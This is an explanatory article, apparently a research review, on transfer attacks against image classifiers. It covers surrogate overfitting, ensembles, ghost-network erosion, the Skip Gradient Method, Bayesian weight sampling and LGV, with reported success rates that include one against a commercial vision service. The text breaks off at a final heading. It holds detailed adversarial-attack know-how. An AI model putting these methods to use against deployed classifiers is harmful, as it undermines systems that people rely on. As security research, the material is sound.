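# Simulating unseen target models in transfer attacks: weight perturbation and random feature mixing

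## Transfer attacks and the limits of a single surrogate

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research on adversarial examples concerns images, and the altered picture usually looks the same as the original to a person. An image classifier is typically a neural network that takes in a picture's pixels, computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible label, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The network's learned numbers are its weights, or parameters, and the values its intermediate layers compute for a given picture are its features, or activations.

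A transfer attack builds an adversarial example on one model, the surrogate, and then tries it on another, the target (or "victim model"). The attacker can read all of the surrogate's weights but can neither inspect nor query the target. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one specific wrong label (a targeted attack). Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer between models.

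Adversarial images optimized on one network, the surrogate, often fail to fool another. Since 2018, researchers have tried to fix this by altering the surrogate during the attack, such as by deleting some of its connections, shifting its weights or mixing other activations into its layers. The image then has to fool many variants of the surrogate, which are meant to stand in for the targets the attacker cannot see. These methods could work even if the variants do not resemble those targets.

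### How the basic attack works

The attacker usually measures how wrong the network is with the cross-entropy loss L(f(x), y), which is large when the network f gives the true label y of image x a low probability. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed keeping only the sign of the gradient and changing every pixel by the full permitted amount in a single step. This was enough to change the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

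The iterative version takes many small steps. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) credits it to Kurakin and colleagues, whose *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) also showed that many adversarial images still fool a classifier after a phone camera has photographed them. Each step is

x(t+1) = Project[ x(t) + a · sign(∇L(f(x(t)), y)) ]

where x(0) is the clean image, a is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image. Project pulls back any pixel that has drifted further from its original value than the limit ε. That limit is typically 16/255: brightness runs from 0 to 255, and no pixel may move by more than 16 levels. With ten steps of 1.6/255, a common setting, a pixel reaches the limit only if every step pushes it the same way. A targeted attack puts the chosen label in place of y and steps downhill, lowering the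 loss.

Most later methods add momentum, which *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced to stabilize the update direction. Each step follows the sign of a running total of gradients, g(t+1) = μ·g(t) + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁, instead of the latest gradient alone.

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that get the intended result on a given model. Most attack papers calculate it over all the examples, but Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a "fooling rate" calculated only over those that already fool the surrogate. The choice hardly matters for the plain iterative attack, which nearly always fools the surrogate, but it can matter for methods that give up some success on the surrogate to transfer better.

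### Overfitting to the surrogate

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well attacks transfer between models in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They ran the plain iterative attack on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and it succeeded on 99.6% of images. The same images fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time. They fooled ViT, a vision transformer that cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another through attention, 7.5% of the time.

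In the same benchmark, the simpler one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images, but it beat the iterative attack on both VGG-16 (54.6%) and ViT (11.9%). The extra steps made the attack succeed almost every time on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but less often on the other two models. This is overfitting, where the image is being fitted and the surrogate is the only training example. Adding momentum to the iterative attack raises its success rate to 57.9% on VGG-16 and 14.5% on ViT without lowering it on ResNet-50.

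How well an attack transfers depends on the surrogate. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a close relative of the iterative attack from ResNet-50. Its success rate was 100% on ResNet-50 itself and averaged 6.2% on three more recent architectures. They then switched to a Swin-B that had undergone adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples so that it resists them. From this surrogate, the same simple attack averaged 78.5% on ordinary targets.

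They interpret this as a sign that an untargeted attack at 16/255 can succeed by damaging the picture, without exploiting any weakness the two networks share. Their results at 4/255 fit this interpretation, since images built on a robust ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time, although the two have the same architecture. The same concern applies to most success rates in this field, because untargeted attacks at 16/255 are the usual test.

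Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar advantage for robust surrogates with a different attack, though the advantage was much larger against adversarially trained targets. Ordinary targets kept 26.6% accuracy on images from adversarially trained surrogates and 32.9% on images from ordinary ones. Adversarially trained targets kept 13.2% and 48.1%, respectively.

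### How much depends on random weights

An attacker can reason about a target's architecture and training method, but not about the random weights the network starts with before training. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, measured how much transfer depends on these initial weights. They trained 102 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The copies differed only in their initial random weights. Two served as surrogates and the other 100 as targets.

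For each of 100 test images, Katzir and Elovici built 100 matched pairs of adversarial examples, one on the first surrogate and one on the second, with identical attack settings. They then checked whether both examples in a pair had the same result on the targets. The results matched 80% of the time when any wrong label counted as a success, and 82% when the target had to give the same wrong label as the surrogate. Most of these matches were cases where both examples failed, and agreement fell to 27% and 14% after excluding pairs in which neither example fooled any target.

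Dropping joint failures lowers the figures because it removes only cases in which the surrogates agreed, so 14% makes the two networks look less alike than they are. Katzir and Elovici also used an unusual attack, a version of HopSkipJump. It follows the surrogate's decision boundary (the surface in image space where the predicted label changes), so its examples sit only just on the wrong side. A small shift of the boundary in another network is enough to undo such an example. The sign-gradient attack keeps perturbing the image until its steps run out and probably leaves more margin, so the percentages may not apply to it.

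*TREND* (2020) trained ten models from different random seeds, used each in turn as the surrogate against the other nine, and found that the number of images that transferred barely changed. I think this is compatible with the previous finding, even though the two seem to conflict, because the set of images that transfer can change while its size stays about the same.

Random weights may decide which images get through and still leave the total almost unchanged.

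Katzir and Elovici trace the effect to gaps in the training data. Training images determine the decision boundary where they are dense, but where they are sparse, the training signal is weak and the boundary stays roughly where the initial weights happened to put it. They conclude that an attacker cannot predict whether a particular example will fool a particular target, so transfer is of little use to anyone who cannot risk a failed attempt, such as a traveller trying to get past an airport's face recognition. This matters less to an attacker who can tolerate failures and cares about the average success rate. The study suggests that, if part of the surrogate's boundary depends on chance, such an attacker could build each image on several surrogates trained from different initial weights.

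### Attacking several networks at once

Attacking several trained models together predates the study. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) built targeted examples on each of five ImageNet classifiers separately and found that the chosen label carried over to another network in 0% to 4% of cases. When they instead attacked the averaged output probabilities of four networks and tested on the fifth, the label carried over in 11% to 46% of cases, depending on which network they held out. The ensemble images were more heavily distorted than the single-network ones, but raising the distortion had not helped the single-network attack. The held-out network correctly classified at most 6% of the untargeted examples built on the ensemble.

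By 2018, ensembles were a standard recommendation for transfer attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reported transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and data, and listed ensembles as one strategy for an attacker who cannot query the target.

Adding networks to the ensemble takes more computation, because somebody has to train each one and the attacker has to run it forwards and backwards at every step to get its gradient. Each added network also helps less than the last. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024; a different group, despite the names), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, attacked up to 64 networks together and found that targeted success grew with the logarithm of their number, so each doubling of the ensemble added roughly the same number of percentage points. Plain averaging worked poorly in large ensembles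 because the networks' gradients conflicted and largely cancelled out, so the group needed an optimiser that favours directions the networks have in common.

An attacker can save computation by attacking only a few of the networks at each step and drawing different ones at the next. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) tested this. With two networks per step, a ten-step attack can use twenty networks while running only two at a time. Success rose steadily with the number of networks used, but more slowly beyond about twenty. An attacker can therefore get much of the benefit of a large ensemble by using different networks in turn, which is a reason to try generating them from a single trained network.

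### The expected loss over variants

Write f_v for a variant of the surrogate, where v records what the attacker changed, and d for the perturbation added to the image. The methods that follow share one objective:

maximise E_v[ L(f_v(x + d), y) ], with no pixel of d larger than ε

E_v is the average over variants drawn from a distribution the attacker chooses. If that distribution contains only the original network, the formula reduces to the basic attack. If it gives equal probability to several separately trained networks, the formula describes an ensemble attack on their average loss. When all the variants come from one trained network, they form a self-ensemble, an approach that began with the "ghost networks" of 2018. A targeted attack minimises the same average with the chosen label in place of y.

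The attacker estimates the average from samples. Each step draws one or a few variants, averages their gradients with respect to the image, and takes the usual signed step. The methods differ mostly in their choice of v. Parameter perturbation shifts, samples or removes weights. Feature mixing replaces a layer's features with a weighted average of those features and the features of another input, usually a clean one.

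The objective contains no target, and that is its weak point. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, make the gap explicit. They define risk as the expected failure of the attack, and split the risk on unseen targets into two parts:

risk on targets = risk on surrogates + (risk on targets − risk on surrogates)

Optimising over variants lowers the first part. The attacker cannot measure the bracketed part, which depends on how the attacker's distribution of models differs from the distribution of real targets. Zheng and colleagues bound it by a measure of the discrepancy between the two distributions, which considers only images that already work well on the surrogates. Their full bound also includes a term for flatness, the property that the loss changes little when the input or the weights move slightly.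 Their example of differing models is a ResNet-50 surrogate and a ViT target, trained on the same data but with different architectures and training strategies. Perturbing the ResNet-50's weights does not change its architecture, so a better average over the perturbed copies does not guarantee that the attack will work on the ViT.

### Varying the image instead of the model

A related family of methods varies the image instead of the network. At each step the attacker transforms the current adversarial image and takes the gradient through the transformation, to find a perturbation that still works after the image is transformed. The input-diversity method of 2018 resizes and pads the image at random. Other methods shift the image sideways or divide its pixel values by powers of two, and Admix blends in a small portion of an image from another class. The survey by Gu and colleagues writes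 the common objective as an expected loss over random transformations T, E_T[L(f(T(x + d)), y)], which has the same form as the objective over model variants.

A transformation followed by a network is a function from images to labels, so one can treat the combination as a new model. The paper that introduced the pixel-scaling method calls this "model augmentation", provided that the transformation leaves the loss on ordinary images roughly unchanged. Zheng and colleagues likewise describe input transformations as attempts to simulate diverse models.

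Resizing or blending the picture leaves the model's weights and decision boundary fixed and changes only where the image meets that boundary, while changing the weights moves the boundary. Feature mixing falls between the two because it keeps the weights fixed, as Admix does, but mixes in the second picture partway through the network, after the early layers have processed the first.

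## Random damage inside one network: ghost networks, 2018 to 2022

Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, were the first to build an attack ensemble by randomly damaging a single trained network. Competition entrants usually combined at most ten networks to limit the computing cost. Li and colleagues instead slightly disturbed the features of one network as an image passed through it. Each random disturbance produces a different classifier, which they call a ghost network because nobody trains or stores it. The attacker generates a ghost, takes its gradient and then discards the ghost.

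### Two forms of erosion

Li and colleagues call the damage "erosion". For networks without shortcuts between layers, they use dropout, a training technique that sets a random share of a layer's features to zero on each pass so that the network cannot rely on any few of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off once training ends. Li and colleagues insert it into a finished network and leave it on during the attack. If x(k) stands for the features entering layer k and f_k for that layer's computation, the damaged layer computes

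g_k(x(k)) = f_k( r(k) * x(k) / (1 − Λ) )

where r(k) is a random mask of zeros and ones and * multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of the mask is zero with probability Λ, the "magnitude of erosion". Dividing by 1 − Λ enlarges the surviving features just enough to keep the expected input to the layer unchanged. At Λ = 0.012, the mask removes about 1.2% of the features and the rest grow by about 1.2%.

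Zeroing a feature has the same effect on the next layer as deleting every weight that multiplies it, so dropout erosion is close to parameter perturbation. Li and colleagues apply dropout erosion to every block of the network. In their preliminary experiments, switching on only the dropout layers that a network already had from training did not produce transferable adversarial examples.

Residual networks such as ResNet-50 need a different treatment. Each block in these networks computes a correction F and adds it to the block's input, which travels unchanged along a shortcut called a skip connection. Skip-connection erosion multiplies the shortcut by a random number:

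x(k+1) = λ(k) · x(k) + F(x(k)), with λ(k) drawn uniformly from [1 − Λ, 1 + Λ]

At Λ = 0.22, a shortcut carries between 78% and 122% of its normal signal. The trained weights inside F do not change.

### How much damage a network can take

Small disturbances compound because each damaged layer feeds the next. Under dropout erosion at Λ = 0.012, a path through 40 damaged layers has a 62% chance of avoiding every zeroed feature, compared with 1.5% at Λ = 0.1. The gradient passes back through the same masks, so heavy erosion destroys both the network's predictions and the signal the attacker needs.

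Li and colleagues therefore chose Λ separately for each network, at the value where accuracy on the ImageNet validation set had dropped by about 10%. Among the three ResNets, deeper networks got a smaller Λ. A signal that passes only through the shortcuts is multiplied by every λ. The product of these λs has a mean of 1 and, for n blocks, a standard deviation of √((1 + Λ²/3)ⁿ − 1).

| Network | Residual blocks | Λ | Standard deviation of the product |
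|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The total disturbance is almost the same for all three, so these networks seem to tolerate a certain amount of damage overall, however many blocks share it. At ResNet-50's setting, ResNet-152 would have a standard deviation of 1.11, about twice as much. Depth alone does not explain the differences, because Inception v4 has more layers than Inception v3, yet the same rule gave it twice the dropout rate (0.012 against 0.006).

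### A different ghost at every step

Averaging over many ghosts at every step would take as much computation as a standard ensemble attack. Li and colleagues instead use a "longitudinal ensemble", which attacks only one ghost per step. For each step, the attacker draws new random masks or multipliers for the whole network and takes one ordinary attack step on the damaged version.

Ten steps use ten ghosts and need about as much computation as ten steps on the original network. The image accumulates the effects of all ten ghosts. Momentum combines them more directly by keeping a running total of their gradients. Li and colleagues set its decay factor to 1, so every earlier ghost's gradient has the same weight as the latest.

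*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) warns that attacking models one after another might overfit the image to each in turn, and proposes shuffling their order. This mainly matters when a few trained networks are attacked in a fixed cycle, since ghost networks sampled anew at each step have no fixed order to shuffle.

### The central experiment

Li and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet images that all nine of their networks classified correctly. Six of the networks were trained normally and three adversarially. The attacks were untargeted and took ten steps within a perturbation limit of 8/255, half the usual limit. The table gives the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, averaged over all targets except ResNet-50 itself.

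| What the attack uses | Relative cost | Plain attack | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The undamaged network | 1 | 16.3% | 29.4% |
| One ghost, kept for all ten steps | 1 | 8.4% | 17.4% |
| Ten ghosts, one per step | 1 | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Ten ghosts, averaged at every step | 10 | 28.8% | 44.5% |
| 100 ghosts, ten new ones per step | 10 | 35.9% | 50.6% |

An attacker who damages the network once and keeps that version loses almost half of the original success rate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the ghost being a worse classifier than the original network. Changing the damage between steps, at the same strength and with the same amount of computation, raises success by 15 points for the plain attack and 22 points with momentum, which more than makes up the loss.

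Averaging ten ghosts at every step takes ten times as much computation as using them in turn and adds only about five points. An attacker with that much computation does better by drawing ten new ghosts at each step.

All six ordinary networks gained from taking ten ghosts in turn, but by different amounts. With momentum, the gain was 8 to 10 points on the three ResNets and about 4 on the two Inception networks. The ResNets had skip-connection erosion and the Inceptions had dropout erosion, so either the architecture or the form of damage could explain the difference. On the Inceptions, averaging ten ghosts at every step of the plain attack was no better than using them in turn. With 100 ghosts, the plain attack reached 60.1% for ResNet-152, against 35.9% for both smaller ResNets. Li and colleagues give no reason for this unusual jump, and the smaller networks are probably a better guide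 to what 100 ghosts can do.

### Ghosts against separately trained networks

Li and colleagues also trained two more copies of ResNet-50 to compare ghosts with a real ensemble. These results average over all nine networks, including the surrogate, which raises the score of a single undamaged ResNet-50 to 25.5% for the plain attack and 37.2% with momentum. Attacking the three trained copies together gave 33.6% and 46.8%. Using 30 ghosts of one copy, with the same amount of computation per step, gave 38.3% and 52.5%. Spreading the 30 ghosts over all three copies raised the scores only to 41.1% and 54.3%.

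The ghost networks paper concludes that the number of different networks matters and that training each one independently is less necessary. The experiment supports this for an attacker with a fixed budget, since 30 ghosts of one network outperformed three trained copies. Because the numbers were unequal, it does not show that a ghost is as useful as a trained network. A comparison with 30 independently trained ResNet-50s would have tested that.

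Ghost networks still helped when the attacker already had several architectures. Li and colleagues attacked five of the six ordinary networks together and tested on the sixth. Adding erosion raised success by 7 to 17 points, depending on the held-out network and the attack. When they attacked all six and tested on the adversarially trained networks, the gains were 5 to 10 points from a much lower base. They also added erosion to the winning attack from the NeurIPS 2017 competition, a momentum attack on eight networks. Its average success against the three best defences rose from 33.6% to 39.6%, but its success against the strongest, TsAIL, rose only from 13.6% to 14.8%.

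### Do the ghosts differ as real networks do?

To find out how varied the ghosts were, Li and colleagues compared three ghosts of one ResNet-50 with the three trained copies. For each image, they took the probabilities that two networks assigned to the labels, X and Y, and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(X‖Y) = ½·D(X‖Z) + ½·D(Y‖Z), where Z = (X + Y)/2

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The result is zero when two networks give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. On average over the ImageNet validation set, the ghost networks differed from one another at least as much as the separately trained copies did.

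This is weaker evidence of realistic variety than it may seem. A ghost is less accurate than its parent, and random extra mistakes alone make two networks disagree more often, whereas separately trained copies disagree while keeping their full accuracy. The divergence also measures differences between predictions on clean images, but a transfer attack depends on whether the same change to an image raises the loss in both networks. The ghosts could therefore vary as much as real networks but in different ways.

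Erosion might improve transfer even if the eroded networks don't resemble any target model. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) treats skip-connection erosion as roughly equivalent to adding noise to the network's output. It argues that this noise leads to perturbations with smaller "interactions", meaning that the effect of changing one part of the image depends less on changes elsewhere.

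### Reweighting the gradient without randomness

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, also worked on the shortcuts of residual networks but used no random variants. Their Skip Gradient Method runs the image forward through the undamaged network and changes only the gradient on its way back. In a residual network, the chain rule gives one factor per block:

∇L = (∂L/∂x(n)) · (1 + ∂F_n/∂x(n−1)) · … · (1 + ∂F_1/∂x(0))

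The 1 in each factor comes from the skip connection, and the other term comes from the residual branch, F. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum over every route from the output back to the input, where each route takes either the skip connection or the branch at each block. The Skip Gradient Method multiplies every branch term by a constant γ between 0 and 1. This multiplies the weight of a route through m branches by γ^m, so with γ = 0.5 a route through three branches keeps an eighth of its weight. The method adds almost no computation.

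Wu and colleagues got the idea from a test on ResNet-18. An ordinary iterative attack on it fooled VGG-19 on 52.5% of images. When they removed the gradient through the last two residual branches and kept only the shortcuts there, success rose to 62.1%. They applied γ = 0.5 to eight surrogates, with Inception v3 as the target and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Success rose from 22.8% to 36.7% for ResNet-50 and from 36.0% to 65.5% for DenseNet-201, which has far more shortcuts.

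On ResNets a stronger reduction worked better, and transfer kept improving as γ fell to 0.2. At that setting, attacks from ResNet-152 fooled Inception v3 57.2% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the plain attack and 50.2% for the momentum attack. The best γ depended mostly on the surrogate and hardly on the target, so an attacker can choose it by testing on a second model they have.

Wu and colleagues think the method works because shortcuts preserve low-level information about the image, which different networks share more than they share high-level features. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, extended it to vision transformers, whose blocks have one shortcut around the attention module and another around the layers that follow. They also adapted it to Inception networks, which have parallel routes of different lengths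 instead of shortcuts, and reported gains in almost all cases.

Unlike ghost networks, the Skip Gradient Method improves transfer without simulating another model, so a gain in transfer is not enough to show that a method has imitated the targets. The Skip Gradient Method's forward pass leaves the surrogate's predictions unchanged, and the altered gradient is generally not the gradient of any actual network. The attacker can also cut the gradient's branch terms by 80% without reducing the surrogate's accuracy, whereas the erosion in ghost networks has to stay mild.

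However, the same explanation does not directly apply to ghost networks. Skip-connection erosion scales the shortcuts up as often as down, and its multipliers average 1, so it does not consistently favour the shortcuts over the branches.

### Dual-Stage Network Erosion and targeted tests

Duan, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack via Dual-Stage Network Erosion*, combined random damage with a preference for skip connections. Their method disturbs the features in two stages. Like Li and colleagues' method, it attacks a new variant of the network at each step and needs a similar amount of computation. On residual networks, they found that biasing the blocks towards their skip connections improved transfer significantly.

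Wang, Wu and Chen (2022) used both erosion methods as baselines in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*. They describe a process that first removes 1% of the features by dropout, then multiplies the surviving values by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, so that these also vary from step to step. In residual networks, it also scales the shortcuts by between 0.86 and 1.14, a narrower range than the ghost networks' 0.78 to 1.22 on ResNet-50, and adds a bias factor of 0.8.

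Li and colleagues had tested only untargeted attacks. In the 2024 version of their paper, Wang, Wu and Chen added ghost networks to a strong targeted attack that already combined momentum with several image transformations. They used 1,000 images, 100 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The results depended heavily on the surrogate. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, ghost networks raised targeted success on ResNet-50 from 37.8% to 53.3% and on Inception v3 from 13.9% to 28.0%. With ResNet-50, success on three targets rose by between 1.6 and 5.6 percentage points. With Inception v3, the attack was already weak, and ghost networks reduced its success on DenseNet-121 from 5.9% to 1.5%.

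The loss on Inception v3 may come from too much damage. Wang, Wu and Chen used a dropout rate of 0.012 throughout, the value Li and colleagues had chosen for Inception v4 and twice the value they had chosen for Inception v3. Wang, Wu and Chen also found that targeted success with ghosts fell steeply as they raised the dropout rate from 0.1 towards 0.9, which fits with erosion compounding with depth. They argue that damage reduces the success of targeted attacks more because the image has to acquire features of the chosen class, and random dropout can remove the parts of the surrogate that recognise those features.

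Ghosts did help against targets unlike the surrogates. Wang, Wu and Chen attacked four convolutional networks together and tested the resulting images on seven vision transformers and other non-convolutional networks. Adding ghosts raised the average targeted success rate from 27.8% to 31.9%. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service whose design is secret, targeted attacks succeeded on 43 of 100 images with ghosts, up from 27 without them.

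## Sampling the surrogate's weights, 2022 to 2025

Instead of disturbing a network's features, as ghost networks do, an attacker can disturb its weights directly. The simplest way is to add a small random number to every weight, take one attack step, and draw new random numbers for the next. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, tried this first and then found that a few extra epochs of training produce much better variants than random noise does. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.)

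### Random noise on every weight

Gubri and colleagues drew the noise from a zero-mean Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.005. The surrogates were ordinary ResNet-50s, and the targets were eight convolutional networks, including another ResNet-50. The attacks were untargeted and took 50 steps. Their limit was 4/255, a quarter of the usual one, so success should depend less on damaging the picture.

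The noise raised the average success rate from 23.1% to 31.4%, and every target became easier to fool. Ghost networks reached 33.6% in the same test. Only a narrow range of noise levels helped. At the chosen level, the noisy copies together classified clean images as accurately as the original network, at about 76%.

Adding the noise to the image gradient instead of the weights did not help at any strength, so random jitter in the attack's steps cannot explain the gain, and the noise has to pass through the network to help.

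Adding noise to a ResNet's weights also disrupts its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features using averages stored during training. Those averages no longer fit the network once the weights change, so Gubri and colleagues recomputed them for each noisy copy by running a tenth of the training data through it.

### Why the noise needs curvature

A linear model shows what averaging over weight noise can and cannot do. Suppose the surrogate gives an image x the score s = w·x, with one weight per pixel. The gradient of the score with respect to the image is w. After adding noise e to the weights, the gradient is w + e. If the noise has mean zero,

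E[w + e] = w + E[e] = w

Averaging the score's gradient over any number of noisy copies gives the gradient of the original network. A single copy gives the same gradient plus a random error. Taking the sign of each noisy gradient changes this result only slightly. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the most common sign for each pixel is still the sign of its original weight, and the steps become less consistent only for pixels with small weights.

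Attacks usually follow the gradient of a loss, which is a curved function of the score. Write the loss as ℓ(s) and let each entry of e have variance σ². Expanding to second order in the noise gives

E[∇L] ≈ ℓ′(s)·w + σ²·ℓ″(s)·x + ½σ²·‖x‖²·ℓ‴(s)·w

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The third points along the same line and changes only the gradient's length. The second points along the image, because larger pixel values make the noisy score more variable. When the loss curves upwards, a more variable score has a higher average loss. If the loss is a straight line, ℓ″ and ℓ‴ are zero and the second and third terms vanish.

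In a deep network, the score is also a curved function of the weights. The same expansion then gives

E[∇L(x; w + e)] ≈ ∇[ L(x; w) + ½σ²·T(x) ]

where T(x) is the sum, over all weights, of the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. T is negative when the loss sits near a peak that most changes to the weights would lower, and positive when such changes tend to raise it. The averaged attack therefore avoids images that fool only one exact set of weights.

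Gubri and colleagues stopped the expansion at first order, where the noise changes how individual gradients scatter around their average but not the average itself. This scatter depends on the network's structure, unlike the scatter from noise added directly to the gradient. It could also help by moving the image to places where the gradient is different, but this again requires a curved loss, because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere.

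### Guessing the target's weights

Independent noise of equal size on every weight is a crude guess at how two trained networks differ. Two years before LGV, the same group proposed a more principled guess in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020). They considered an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data but not its weights. The weights depend on random starting values and the random order of the training images, so to the attacker they are a random draw.

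The attacker needs the distribution that Bayesian statistics calls the posterior. It comes from starting with a prior, a distribution over plausible weights before seeing any data, and updating it with the training data. Gubri and colleagues argue that ordinary training ends at weights distributed approximately according to this posterior, though they acknowledge that this claim rests on experiments and lacks a definitive proof. The best transferable image then minimises the average probability of the true label over the posterior.

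Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so the attacker samples from it with cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each training cycle starts with a high learning rate, which moves the network to a new region of weight space. As the rate then falls, the method adds noise to the updates and the attacker saves several sets of weights. On ImageNet, each cycle lasted 45 epochs and produced three networks. As with ghost networks, the attack uses a different saved network at each step.

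On ImageNet, an attacker would need four to six independently trained ResNet-50s to match this surrogate against another ResNet-50. Training that many would take 2.5 to 3.5 times as much computation. With a single architecture and equal training, sampling also helped against other architectures. Within a perturbation limit of 4/255, the attack's success rate on EfficientNet-B0 rose from 12.8% to 31.1%, compared with 17.7% for ghost networks. Randomly resizing and padding the image did slightly better, at 32.6%.

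The Bayesian argument does not fully explain these results. An EfficientNet's weights are not a draw from a ResNet-50's posterior, because the two architectures have different sets of weights. Gubri and colleagues extend the theory by averaging over several candidate architectures, but the gain from sampling a single one must come from something else. They infer that the adversarial directions of different architectures partly coincide.

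### Large Geometric Vicinity

LGV keeps the idea of saving networks during training but starts from a finished network and needs far less computation. It works as follows:

1. Take a trained network and continue training it on the same data for ten epochs, with a high learning rate that never falls.
2. Save the weights four times per epoch, which gives 40 networks.
3. Shuffle the saved networks.
4. Attack them in that order, using one network per step, and start again from the first if the attack has more steps than there are networks.

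The learning rate is the most important setting. Training normally reduces it so that the network can settle into a minimum of the loss. Gubri and colleagues kept it at 0.05, half the original training's starting rate. The training loss jumped from 0.95 to 3.1 as the network left its minimum, and the weights then moved around a wider region. Rates between 0.01 and 0.1 worked reliably. At a rate of 1, training became chaotic and the attack's success rate against another ResNet-50 fell to 9%.

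The extra training takes less than 8% of the computation used to train the original network, and five epochs give nearly the same results for most targets. The attack requires the same amount of computation as before. The table shows success rates against three of the eight targets and my averages over all eight.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception v3 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
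| One ordinary ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 17.5% | 5.3% | 23.1% |
| Random weight noise | 60.6% | 22.9% | 6.6% | 31.4% |
| Ghost networks | 63.9% | 24.8% | 6.8% | 33.6% |
| One network with the average LGV weights | 84.9% | 44.2% | 12.2% | 50.3% |
| The same network with random noise | 90.2% | 49.9% | 13.5% | 55.8% |
| LGV | 95.4% | 69.3% | 25.3% | 70.9% |

LGV roughly tripled the average success rate of the plain attack. It also beat every combination of momentum, random resizing, ghost networks and the Skip Gradient Method that Gubri and colleagues tried. The best of these combinations averaged 57.4%. The saved networks are worse classifiers than the original, and even their combined predictions are correct on only 70.8% of clean images, about five points fewer than the original's.

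Adding momentum and random resizing to LGV raised its average success rate to 81.6% and nearly doubled its success on Inception v3. Adding ghost networks lowered the average slightly. The Skip Gradient Method lowered it further, although it helped against VGG-19 and both Inception networks. Gubri and colleagues think both methods may be poor approximations of sampling nearby weights, which LGV does directly.

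### Why trained directions beat random ones

Gubri and colleagues attribute part of the gain to flatness. They measured it with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue, which gives the greatest curvature in any direction, was 558 for the original network, 168 on average for the saved networks, and 30 for the single network with their average weights. Moving each network the same distance in random directions raised its loss by 6.67, 1.12 and 0.40, respectively.

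The loss was flatter around LGV's weights, and it was also flatter around the adversarial images made from them. For 500 test images, Gubri and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane through the clean image, an adversarial image from the original network and one from LGV. The original network's loss had narrow peaks, while LGV's images lay on broad ones. A target ResNet-50's loss had a similar shape to LGV's but was slightly shifted. Gubri and colleagues propose that the surrogate's and target's losses are generally misaligned in this way, so an image on a broad peak of one is more likely to have a high loss on the other.

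However, flatness alone is not enough to make a good surrogate. The individual saved networks are flatter than the original, but most are worse surrogates when attacked individually. Averaging their weights produces a much better surrogate. Attacking this single network, without varying its weights between steps, achieves 27 points of LGV's 48-point gain over the plain attack.

The linear argument above helps explain this. The saved networks' deviations from their average sum to zero, so to first order the averaged network's gradient equals the average gradient of all 40. Attacking only the averaged network can therefore give part of the benefit of attacking many networks.

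The remaining 21 points come from varying the weights around that average, and the gain depends on the directions chosen. Adding random noise to the averaged network's weights gains 5.5 points. The differences between the saved networks and their average span a subspace of at most 39 dimensions, in a weight space with more than 25 million. When Gubri and colleagues drew random combinations of these differences, the resulting networks worked nearly as well as the saved ones.

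Gubri and colleagues also took the differences from a second, independently trained ResNet-50 and added them to the first network's average weights. These differences beat random noise by 8.6 points on average but did 7.5 points worse than the first network's own. They also beat random noise by 10 points when added to an ordinary ResNet-50 at half their length. They worked much worse there at full length, probably because an ordinary network sits in a sharper minimum and tolerates only smaller changes.

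Gubri and colleagues conclude that the subspace has general properties that help transfer. But the units in two independently trained networks have no common order, so a direction that changes a particular feature in one network need not change the same feature in the other. The borrowed differences may instead help because they reflect how far each layer's weights typically move, which random noise of equal size everywhere does not. Testing random noise scaled layer by layer would help separate the two explanations.

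How much each direction helps the attack also depends on the target. Gubri and colleagues sorted the directions by how much the saved weights varied along them. Directions with more variation contributed proportionally more to success against another ResNet-50, but all directions contributed about equally against Inception v3. The way a ResNet-50's weights vary in training therefore seems most informative about similar targets.

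### The Bayesian attack

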